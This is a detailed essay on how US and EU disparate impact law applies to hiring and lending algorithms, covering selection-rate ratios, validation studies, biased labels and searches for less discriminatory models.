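The usual pool for a hiring model is everyone it assessed. In *Essop*, the British case about an unexplained gap in test results, Lady Hale said that the pool should generally contain everyone the practice affects, whether it helps or harms them, and no one else. But applicants may already be a filtered group. Many women under six feet tall won't apply to a stockroom with a six-foot rule, so figures for applicants will understate the rule's effect. If an advertising algorithm shows a vacancy mainly to men, the applicant pool won't include the women who never heard of the vacancy.

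Measured disparate impact can also depend on whether the analysis combines different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. Across all positions combined, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90.

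Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. They defined adverse impact as an impact ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions. A combined figure can hide such gaps. In their hypothetical example, a system recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but its totals for men and women could still be equal.

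Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. If the acceptance rate is 80% for one job and 20% for another, a group that mostly applies for the second will have a lower overall rate, even if each job's rate is the same for every group. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each position separately, as federal guidance on adverse impact also does. They note that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but that its example calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

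### Ratios and significance tests

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC plans to rescind. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the worked example, the employer's ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, well below the threshold.

A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. It divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if both groups had the same prospects:

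z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. In the worked example p is 0.4, so the standard error is √[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/600 + 1/400)], or about 0.032. Dividing the difference of 0.25 by the standard error gives a z of about 7.9. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20.

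The two measures can disagree:

| | Higher-rate group selected | Other group selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worked example | 300 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 0.50 | 7.9 |
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Very large employer | 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |
| Worked example with 40 places moved to group B | 260 of 600 | 140 of 400 | 0.81 | 2.6 |

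The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its result is not statistically significant. If it had selected one more person from the second group, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. Ratios from such small groups are unreliable, because if a coin toss decided each of the 40 applications, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time.

The very large employer passes the four-fifths rule, but its one-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Because z depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, quadrupling the number of applicants at the same selection rates would double z without changing anyone's chances. In the last row, the employer from the worked example has moved just enough places to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the remaining gap is still statistically significant.

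Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as evidence of disparate impact if the numbers are small and the result is not significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, report that courts generally look for both kinds of significance. They also complain that machine-learning researchers often treat the four-fifths rule as the whole of disparate impact law.

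Not every court requires the gap to be large enough to matter in practice. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a hair drug test that more than 99% of white police officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed. The court held that a statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of the case, rejecting the city's argument that the difference was too small to matter.

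The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If a benefits agency flags 1% of one group and 4% of another for fraud, the shares not flagged are 99% and 96%. Their ratio is 0.97, which passes the four-fifths rule even though people in the second group are four times as likely to be flagged. The rule suits decisions that select a sizeable share of people for something good, but works badly for rare penalties.

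### Ranked lists, small groups and overlapping groups

Some software only ranks applicants and lets recruiters decide how far down the list to read, so there is no single selection rate to measure. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.5 if recruiters stop after the people who score 0.8. If they continue through everyone who scores 0.5, they select 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and the ratio rises to 0.75. The ratio therefore depends on how far recruiters read, which the software company may not know. For tools that give scores, New York City's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. But scoring above the median is of little use to an applicant if recruiters read only the first 50 names on a list of 1,000.

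When a group is small, a significance test may fail to confirm even a large disadvantage. Suppose that 20 of an employer's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the employer selects half of the other 980. The employer fails the four-fifths rule if it selects seven or fewer of the 20, but the difference in selection rates is statistically significant only if it selects five or fewer. Combining data from several rounds of hiring would help, provided the job and the model had stayed the same.

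Small numbers become a bigger problem when checking combinations of protected characteristics, because each subgroup is smaller. Comparing one characteristic at a time, however, can miss a disparity. A model might assess 100 men and 100 women from each of two groups, selecting 60 men and 40 women from the first and 40 men and 60 women from the second. The selection rate is 50% for each group and for each sex, but women in the first group and men in the second are two-thirds as likely to be selected as the others. An and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in GPT-3.5, which favoured Black women's names and marked down Black men's.

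Under official answers to questions about the guidelines, published in 1979, employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women, although the apparent exclusion of one might suggest discrimination. In 1980 a federal appeals court recognised that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. But the number of comparisons grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Five racial groups, two sexes and two age bands make 20 subgroups, and an auditor who tests each at the usual 5% significance level can expect one false alarm on average, even if the model treats them all alike.

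Bommasani and colleagues faced the same problem with positions, since chance alone could produce about 39 significant results across the 772 they tested. They first counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, then applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms to 5%, which left the 82. A lawyer who searches hundreds of positions for the worst one needs such a correction, but an applicant who challenges a single position chosen before seeing the results does not.

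### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

All these calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to, and that information is often missing. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out these applicants, along with many positions that had too few reports, so they expect that they undercounted the people affected. They also cannot tell from their data whether Black applicants who withheld their race fared better or worse than those who gave it. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert in *Mobley* did not analyse age because the plaintiffs' data did not include it. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except for mortgages.

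Investigators sometimes estimate race from people's surnames and addresses. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data to combine the two. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, which makes the odds that the applicant does 1.5 to 1. If members of group B are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. Meta agreed to use a version of this method to check who saw its housing advertisements.

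Errors in these estimates often make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the people labelled as group A in the worked example belonged to group B, and a fifth of those labelled as group B belonged to group A, the measured selection rates would be 45% and 30%, and the ratio would appear to be 0.67 instead of 0.5. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to selection. That assumption may be wrong, because the method is better at identifying Black people who live in segregated neighbourhoods, whose credit records may differ from those of Black people elsewhere.

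### Whether plaintiffs lack law or data

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, think that missing information is the main reason so few of these cases succeed. They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people, contrary to the common view that it cannot cope with algorithms. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager's judgement may vary with mood or the time of day. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they value being able to rerun an algorithm, and they add that an investigator can try another model and measure the difference. They also call algorithms "flat", meaning that each is a single process rather than a mixture of motives, habits and office culture. Showing that a model's results disadvantage a group does not require understanding how the model works.

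Applicants rarely know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own results. Kim and Eisler propose three remedies: letting testers submit invented applications and sue over what they find, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit aggregate results. Testers would help least with disparate impact, because they choose the qualifications on their applications. They can discover that a name affects a model's score, but not that real applicants from group B tend to score lower.

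The study by Chien and colleagues supports part of this argument. They searched legal databases and public records up to May 2025 and found 15 lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over discrimination by algorithms. They identified five difficulties, two of which were caused by missing information. Companies kept poor records or withheld them, and investigators didn't know people's race. By contrast, data helped borrowers suing Navy Federal Credit Union over racial disparities. Federal law makes mortgage lenders report their decisions, and the borrowers could cite research based on those reports.

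The other difficulties would remain even if plaintiffs had all the data. One is that companies often feed one algorithm's score into another, which makes algorithms look less flat than Kim and Eisler suggest. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent over a tenant-screening score that relied partly on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also argued that the score ignored the housing vouchers that guaranteed landlords part of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. In such a case, plaintiffs may need to examine several companies' systems to find where a disparity began.

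Investigators can also disagree about how to analyse complete data. After complaints that the Apple Card's lending algorithm disadvantaged women, New York's financial regulator used regression analysis, which compares applicants who are alike in chosen respects, and in 2021 reported no unlawful discrimination. The result depends on what the analyst holds constant. In the worked example, the gap disappears if the analyst compares only applicants with the same score, because the employer decides by score alone.

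### Europe's lack of fixed thresholds

European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The court said the difference did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap was large enough to require justification, though the government could justify the rule.

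The statistical evidence in *Essop* was clearer. Ethnic minority candidates passed the assessment at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and the probability of such a result by chance was about one in a thousand. The claimants did not have to explain the gap, so they could rely mainly on these statistics to show disparate impact.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the EU case law and found no consistent rule about whom to compare, which statistic to use or how large a gap must be. Judges often relied on common sense instead of statistics. The lack of fixed rules lets judges adapt the law to each case, but it leaves developers without a legal threshold to build into software.

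They propose that companies report a standard statistic and leave judges to decide what it means. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected. In the worked example, group B makes up 50% of those rejected and 25% of those selected. The company then repeats the comparison within each set of people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as having applied for the same job, and averages the results. Comparing people who applied for the same job is uncontroversial, but comparing people with the same credit score assumes that the lender is entitled to rely on credit scores, which the borrower may dispute.

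## What an employer or lender must show to justify the model

Once a rejected applicant has shown that a model causes a disparity, the employer must justify using it. Title VII allows a practice that is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but Congress defined neither phrase. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC in 2015 that courts were "all over the map" about how strictly to apply them. Some courts require a "manifest relationship" between a trait and the job and others require a significant correlation with job performance, but none expects a test to be perfect.

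The employer in the worked example could meet either version. Of the 400 people it selects, 320 would perform well, compared with about 214 if it chose 400 at random. Duke Power had no such evidence, because it had never checked whether its tests predicted anything. Judges designed the defence to catch employers who had not looked for a link between the test and the work, so it is much less of a constraint on an employer that builds its test by looking for such links.

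### Validation and the Albemarle case

To validate a selection procedure is to show that it measures or predicts something the job requires. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 recognise three ways to do this:

- Criterion validity means that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. A warehouse might compare applicants' test scores with how many orders they later pack correctly.
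- Content validity means that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, like a typing test for typists.
- Construct validity means that the procedure measures a trait, such as honesty, and that the trait matters for the job.

Most classifiers don't test applicants on samples of the job's work, so Barocas and Selbst think an employer will have to rely on criterion validity or, if the model predicts a trait, construct validity. Criterion validity is the natural choice because training a model already involves finding inputs that correlate with a recorded outcome.

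The Supreme Court's decision in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) shows how a criterion study can fail. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and had openly reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs had to pass tests of nonverbal intelligence and verbal ability. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job-related. The psychologist spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without supervision. They compared the test scores of 105 employees, in ten job groups, with rankings by two supervisors.

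Scores on the nonverbal test correlated significantly with the rankings in three of the ten groups, and scores on at least one form of the verbal test did so in seven. The company required applicants to pass both tests, but the two together correlated significantly with the rankings in only two groups.

The Court objected mainly to the rankings. Each group contained several different jobs, and the company had asked the supervisors which employees "did a better job" than others, whatever job each was doing. Nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors used, or whether they all used the same ones. The study also concentrated on jobs near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, although new applicants would start lower down. It covered experienced workers, all but four of them white, although many applicants were young and some were Black. Nobody had analysed the skills each job needed,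 so a good result for one job was no evidence about another.

An employer that trains a classifier on its managers' annual ratings could face every one of these objections, but it would find statistical significance far easier to show than Albemarle did. With ten workers in a group, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 workers the threshold is about 0.06, and with 10,000 it is about 0.02. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in performance, so a court that asks only for statistical significance will accept almost any model built from a large enough set of records. The scores in the worked example have a correlation of about 0.49 with good performance, so that employer isn't relying on sample size alone.

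The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the guidelines require too much. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study and says the typical employer can't understand them. This may be a burden for a small firm with a written test, but less so for a company that builds classifiers, which would need to record most of the items the office mentions anyway, such as how it measured the outcome and how widely the scores varied.

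### Job-related by construction

Barocas and Selbst argue that a model can be biased through its target, labels, sample or inputs and still be legally justified. If a company has consistently turned away graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, for example, a model trained on its decisions will learn to do the same.

The employer must first show that the target matters to the job, which is easy if the target is something like sales or length of service. It must then show that the model predicts the target. A competently built model will pass, because the trainer chose its weights for that purpose. As Barocas and Selbst read the case law and the guidelines, the employer doesn't also have to show that past discrimination played no part in the patterns the model uses. They conclude that Title VII "would appear to bless" such models, unless there is some practical way to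 prove that the patterns are spurious.

In their testimony to the EEOC, they divide the troublesome models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A model trained on a skewed sample belongs to the first kind, and an employer that validates it properly will, in principle, discover that it predicts badly. Their example of the second kind comes from Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay in a job and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv left distance out because residential segregation can make it a proxy for race, but other companies kept it. An employer that kept it could probably validate its model easily, since the prediction is correct.

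The argument is strong for models that are too accurate, but it understates the employer's legal risk. A model built to predict the outcome at one company may not predict it at another, and under *Albemarle* an employer can't rely on a validation study of a job that differs significantly from the one it is filling. Under the guidelines, employers should also examine their measures of performance for bias, taking particular care with supervisors' ratings. An employer whose labels are biased has therefore not complied, but somebody has to notice the bias.

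Some courts ignore the guidelines and use common sense to decide whether a requirement is obviously connected with the job. This has usually helped employers, but Barocas and Selbst point out that it could hurt one whose model relies on a correlation that no judge would have guessed.

### What validation misses when the labels are wrong

The worked example has so far assumed accurate labels. Suppose instead that supervisors recorded a fifth of group B's good performers as poor. The 182 people recorded as good would then be only 80% of the true number, which is 182 ÷ 0.8 = 227.5. Group B's true base rate would be

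0.455 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 56.9%,

just over two percentage points below group A's 59%. The records show a gap of 13.5 points, and most of it would come from the supervisors.

If the mistakes were equally common at every score, the figures would look like this:

| Score | Group A: perform well | Group B: recorded as performing well | Group B: really perform well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
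| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| **All** | **59%** | **45.5%** | **56.9%** |

An expert validating the model would compare its scores with the second and third columns and find a perfect match. The model would appear equally accurate for both groups because the expert would be checking its predictions against the same mistakes it had learned from. Collecting more data of the same kind would increase confidence in the model without correcting those mistakes.

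In this case the error doesn't change who gets the 400 jobs. The employer already selects everyone in group B who scores 0.8, and the rest of group B are still less likely to do well than the people it selects from group A. The error would matter if the employer had 100 more jobs to fill. The model gives 320 people the same score of 0.5, but the 140 from group B are more likely to do well than the 180 from group A, and an employer who knew this would give all 100 jobs to people from group B. With finer scores, people near the cut-off would lose out in the same way even without the extra jobs.

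Finding this kind of error requires evidence from outside the records. An employer could check whether people in both groups who sell the same amount, or make the same number of mistakes, get the same ratings. It could also ask a second set of supervisors to rate work samples without knowing who produced them. Neither check involves looking inside the model.

Even these checks would miss some biased labels. Barocas and Selbst note that a hostile workplace can make people perform worse, so that even a fair supervisor accurately gives them low ratings. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas writes that one would want to know how the person would have performed in a workplace without discrimination, but no personnel file contains that information. The employer can, however, change the workplace, and Barocas and Selbst suggest that better training or more family-friendly hours might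 make the model's predictions wrong.

### A target that stands for something else

Labels can also accurately record the wrong thing. In the best-known case, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to decide which patients should get extra help with complicated illnesses. It left out race and predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

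*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so their scores understated how ill they were. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Choosing patients by illness instead of by score at that threshold would have raised the Black share of those referred from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new target that combined cost with health, developed with the manufacturer, reduced the disparity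 in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

A validation study that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have shown no problem, because the fault was in treating cost as a measure of need. The researchers could find this fault only because they had a separate record of how ill the patients were.

The pymetrics classifiers in the 2026 study of 156 employers identified applicants who played games the way the employer's current staff did. Current staff are the people the employer hired and kept, so resembling them indicates good work only if the employer was good at hiring. The study does not establish that using current staff as the benchmark caused the disparities it found, but a plaintiff's expert should ask about that choice first.

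Courts have been inconsistent about which targets are acceptable. A year after rejecting the rankings in *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court accepted in *Washington v. Davis* that a police test was good enough if it predicted results in the training course. Barocas and Selbst would begin any analysis with the target. They imagine an employer who searches for an applicant's name, sees an advertisement suggesting a criminal record, and rejects the applicant for a job in which a record is irrelevant. The employer would struggle to defend the rejection however good the prediction was, though the defence would be easier under the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption in favour of background checks.

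Lenders can defend their choice of target more easily than employers can, because a missed payment is easier to establish than good job performance and avoiding losses is an obvious business interest. In housing cases, including those about mortgages, the defendant must show that its policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest. Federal credit rules also define a statistically sound scoring system for the purpose of determining when a lender may consider age. To meet this definition, the lender must build the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically.

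Default also has problems as a label. A lender learns who defaults only among the people it lent to, and the terms of a loan affect whether the borrower can repay it. If a lender used to charge group B higher interest for the same risk, the higher interest caused some of B's defaults. A model trained on those defaults will recommend charging group B more.

### Whether a correlation is enough

In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) starts from the same problem as Barocas and Selbst but thinks the law can deal with it. If "job-related" only means correlated with some aspect of the job, asking whether a data-mined model is job-related is tautological, because the model consists of such correlations. Kim would therefore also require the employer to prove that the model is statistically valid and measures something meaningful.

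To prove the first, an employer would have to show that errors in the data, an unrepresentative sample or badly chosen variables had not biased the results. Kim gives this task to the employer because a plaintiff would otherwise have to trace where the data came from and audit possibly hundreds of thousands of records, while the developer claimed that the data and algorithm were trade secrets.

The second requirement concerns what a correlation means. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the preinstalled one. Some trait may lead people both to change browsers and to stay, or the correlation may be a coincidence. Another study found a correlation between intelligence and "liking" curly fries on Facebook. People can argue about whether a model should rely on facts like these only if they can tell that it does.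 When nobody can tell what a model relies on, Kim would not let an employer justify it merely by pointing to a statistical relationship.

Kim also rejects two easier defences for employers. Courts usually defer to an employer's judgement about which skills a job needs, but an employer that let a computer find the criteria has made no such judgement. Title VII protects professionally developed ability tests, but most of these models don't test ability, because they are built on behaviour that merely correlates with success.

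Coincidence is the easiest of these worries to deal with. If a trainer tries 1,000 useless inputs, about 50 will look significant at the 5% level. If the employer then tests those 50 on a fresh set of workers, only two or three will look significant again. A correlation that keeps appearing in new data is not a coincidence, even if nobody can explain it. It may still stop predicting who stays, since applicants who hear about the browser finding can easily install a new browser without becoming any more likely to stay.

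The demand for proof that the data contain no bias is harder to accept as it stands. No employer could prove that about real records, so Kim's standard would amount to a ban unless courts accepted proof of reasonable checks, such as the comparison of ratings with output described above. The demand for meaning also goes beyond existing law. *Albemarle* endorsed the EEOC's view that a test is acceptable if it is "significantly correlated" with important elements of the work, and the correlation need not be causal. Kim answers that Title VII separately forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Kim reads this as a direct ban on biased classification, for which courts could shape a suitable defence. The words can be read that way, but in 1991 Congress wrote a defence for disparate impact cases into the same section, and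 many judges would think that settles the matter.

### Three standards compared

The Office of Legal Counsel would accept any rational link between a practice and a valid business purpose, which would make most of these difficulties irrelevant. Under *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, the employer needs evidence that the test predicts job performance.

European courts apply a test of proportionality. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store had kept many part-time workers, most of them women, out of its pension scheme. The EU Court of Justice held that the store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need, was an appropriate way to meet it, and was necessary. The test can be demanding, as it was in *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters on poles. The court accepted that preventing theft was a legitimate aim, but did not let the company rely on a claim that tampering in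 the district was common knowledge. Even if the company proved that the high meters worked and that no milder measure would, the Bulgarian court still had to weigh the benefits against the residents' interest in reading their own meters.

| | Any rational link | Demonstrated prediction | EU proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bought-in model that nobody has tested, with a plausible link to the job | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
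| The worked example, with accurate labels | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on the alternatives and on how the court weighs the harm |
| The worked example, with biased labels | Lawful | Lawful unless someone exposes the labels | Unlawful if someone exposes the labels; otherwise as above |

The first row shows the largest practical difference between the two American standards, because many employers buy their models. The second row shows where European law goes further. An American court that follows *Albemarle* does not separately decide whether an accurate test is worth the harm it does, although a plaintiff can still propose an alternative. A European court must decide how many extra good workers justify selecting group B at half the rate of group A, and the case law provides no ratio for that trade-off.

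No standard in the table deals reliably with biased labels. Barocas and Selbst consider a stricter one, under which a test is valid only if it measures a true minimum requirement for the job. That would exclude the faulty models, but they admit that it would "all but halt" the use of data mining, because a model that ranks people by likely performance doesn't measure a minimum requirement for the job.

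### Models that predict less well for one group

A model can be valid overall but nearly useless for some of the people it assesses. Suppose a company validates a test on 1,000 employees, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and the groups have the same average scores and the same average performance. The correlation between scores and performance is 0.5 in group A and zero in group B. The correlation for all 1,000 employees is then 0.45, which a court would probably accept, even though the test doesn't help the company predict how applicants from group B will perform.

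This is why the earlier EEOC guidelines that the Supreme Court applied in *Albemarle* called for separate results for minority and other workers wherever that was feasible. At the mill, this probably wasn't feasible for the senior jobs, because past discrimination had left almost no Black workers in them. In that situation, the guidelines treated evidence from other groups as only provisional, and the employer had to study the missing group once it could. Otherwise an employer could benefit from having excluded people, since their absence would make it impossible to show that the test didn't work for them.

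The sample need not be huge. With 100 employees from group B, a correlation of 0.5 would be easy to detect, so failing to find one would be a clear warning. A sample of four, as at Albemarle, is too small for any result to mean much.

An employer who finds such a difference may be able to fix it by collecting better information about group B, which costs money. Barocas asks whether that cost can justify assessing some people less well than others. A court that requires only a significant correlation for the workforce as a whole in effect accepts that it can, without considering how large the cost is. A work sample might cost a few thousand dollars, which is little for a company that screens millions of applicants but a lot for one that hires ten people a year.

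### When nobody can explain the model

Under the three-step test that Congress enacted in 1991, an American applicant doesn't have to explain how the model works to make the employer prove that using the model is justified.

In practice, an employer may still benefit from a model that is hard to understand. Barocas and Selbst find it hard to imagine a court rejecting a model that has passed a validation study when the court can see the disparity but not what causes it. An employer that bought the model may be unable to inspect or change it, which also makes it hard for a plaintiff to show that the employer refused to adopt a better version. Kim would instead have an employer with an unexplained model lose unless it can offer more than a correlation.

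Kim's rule is too broad if it rules out a model only because its weights are hard to interpret. An employer can test such a model on new workers, check the labels against independent evidence and report the results for each group without explaining any individual score. An employer who can't say where the labels came from has a weaker justification for using the model, because then nobody knows what it predicts. That problem is also easier to fix than weights that are hard to interpret, and an employer could avoid much of it by refusing to buy a model whose seller won't disclose the target and the training data.

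European law's rule on opaque pay systems is much older than the use of classifiers in hiring. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements on top of basic wages, and employees couldn't tell how it calculated them. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

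The court also considered pay supplements for the quality of work. It held that if these systematically went to men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. An American employer could offer the same gap between men's and women's ratings as evidence that its model was accurate.

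## Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer that has justified its model can still lose at the third step of a Title VII case, where the plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative. When employers used written tests, the plaintiff usually had to propose a different selection method and argue about how well it would work. With a classifier, the alternative can be another classifier that predicts the same target from the same records, and anyone who has the records can compare the two. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an alternative almost always exists and that firms should have a legal duty to look for it.

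### Why equally accurate models select different people

Different models can be equally accurate at the same prediction task but make mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black and colleagues give the example of a model that misjudges one person out of ten. There are ten possible models with that accuracy, each wrong about a different person. With more people, there are far more ways to distribute the same number of mistakes, and some of them leave a smaller gap between demographic groups. So reducing a disparity doesn't always reduce accuracy, although people often assume it must.

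Suppose the employer's first model relies partly on the reputation of each applicant's college. The employer trains a second model that uses a short work sample instead. Neither model uses group membership.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected from group A | 300 of 600 (50%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Selected from group B | 100 of 400 (25%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.50 | 0.72 |
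| Selected and would perform well | 320 | 320 |
| Rejected but would have performed well | 216 | 216 |

Each model makes 296 mistakes about 1,000 applicants, so the employer has no business reason to prefer the first. But the choice matters to applicants. In the simplest case, the second model drops 30 people from group A and adds 30 from group B, and 24 of the 30 dropped and 24 of the 30 added would do the job well. The second model still fails the four-fifths rule, so a rejected applicant could challenge it too and ask for a third model.

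The example with ten people shows that mistakes could fall on different people, but a real model can only separate people whose inputs differ. If the employer knew nothing about its applicants except the three scores from the first model, it could not find another rule that selects 400 people and gets 320 good workers. It would need other inputs, or another way of combining the inputs behind the scores. Equally accurate models may also have nearly the same disparity, as Gillis and Spiess found when they refitted a lender's model to different samples. Black and colleagues accept that a large reduction in disparity is not guaranteed.

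### How to run a search

Building a model involves many choices, such as which inputs to use, how to treat missing answers and how many passes to make through the training data. Usually the developer follows one path through these choices and keeps the most accurate result. Searching for a less discriminatory model means trying other paths and measuring the disparity of each result as well as its accuracy. Even retraining with the same inputs and settings can help, because many training methods use random numbers and produce a slightly different model each time.

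A developer can also make the disparity part of the training, so that the trainer minimises

prediction error + w × gap in selection rates,

where w determines how much the gap counts. In a related method, adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and the trainer penalises the first model when the guesses are good. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents this as the online lender's own way of finding alternatives. Such methods usually need each person's race or sex during training. Black and colleagues put more emphasis on retraining and comparing, partly because the developer then needs this information only to test finished models, which they consider legally safer.

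The results of a search might look like this, if every model selects 400 people:

| Model | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Would perform well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 300 | 100 | 0.50 | 320 |
| Second | 270 | 130 | 0.72 | 320 |
| Third | 250 | 150 | 0.90 | 312 |
| Fourth | 279 | 121 | 0.65 | 310 |

The second model beats the first and the fourth on a graph of accuracy against disparity, so the employer can discard those two. The choice between the second and the third depends on whether a ratio of 0.90 is worth losing eight good workers. The developer should calculate all these figures using people whose records were not used in training.

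Trying variations of a model can turn up a less discriminatory alternative but can't prove that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can either find an alternative or prove there is none for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is high enough. An optimisation program searches all possible weights for the smallest gap between groups. The new model must not refuse a larger share of the people who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default, than the original did. These limits protect the lender better than requiring equal overall accuracy, because the two mistakes have different costs. By one rule of thumb, a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default.

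Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public data sets, two types of existing model and three scenarios, such as a market where fewer people repay. They measured the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. The program found a model with a smaller gap every time, though for the more complex type of existing model they let both error rates rise by half a percentage point. In 14 audits it also proved that no linear model could do better. In one audit of credit data, the gap fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. That audit compared people with short and long credit records, a stand-in lenders sometimes use for protected groups. In several others the gap started below one point, so it could not shrink much.

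When the program finds nothing, the lender has evidence that no linear model with those inputs would do better on those data, though a different type of model or a new input might.

### How far the gap can fall

An employer may argue that some disparity is unavoidable because the groups' base rates differ. This is true of a perfect model. With such a model, the employer would hire everyone who would perform well and nobody else, which is 59% of group A and 45.5% of group B. To equalise the rates, it would have to hire 54 people from group B who would perform badly, or turn away 81 from group A who would perform well.

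Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out how accurate a model must be before this conflict begins. They define a model's usefulness, U, as the share of good performers it selects minus λ times the share of poor performers it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a bad selection. A rule with equal selection rates and the same usefulness exists as long as U is no higher than

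1 − min(n_A ÷ n₊, λ × n_B ÷ n₋) × (b_A − b_B).

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and poor performers, and b_A and b_B are the base rates. With λ = 1, the threshold in the worked example is

1 − (400 ÷ 464) × 0.135 ≈ 0.88.

The employer's first model has a usefulness of 320 ÷ 536 − 80 ÷ 464, or about 0.42. It is not nearly accurate enough for the difference in base rates to force a disparity.

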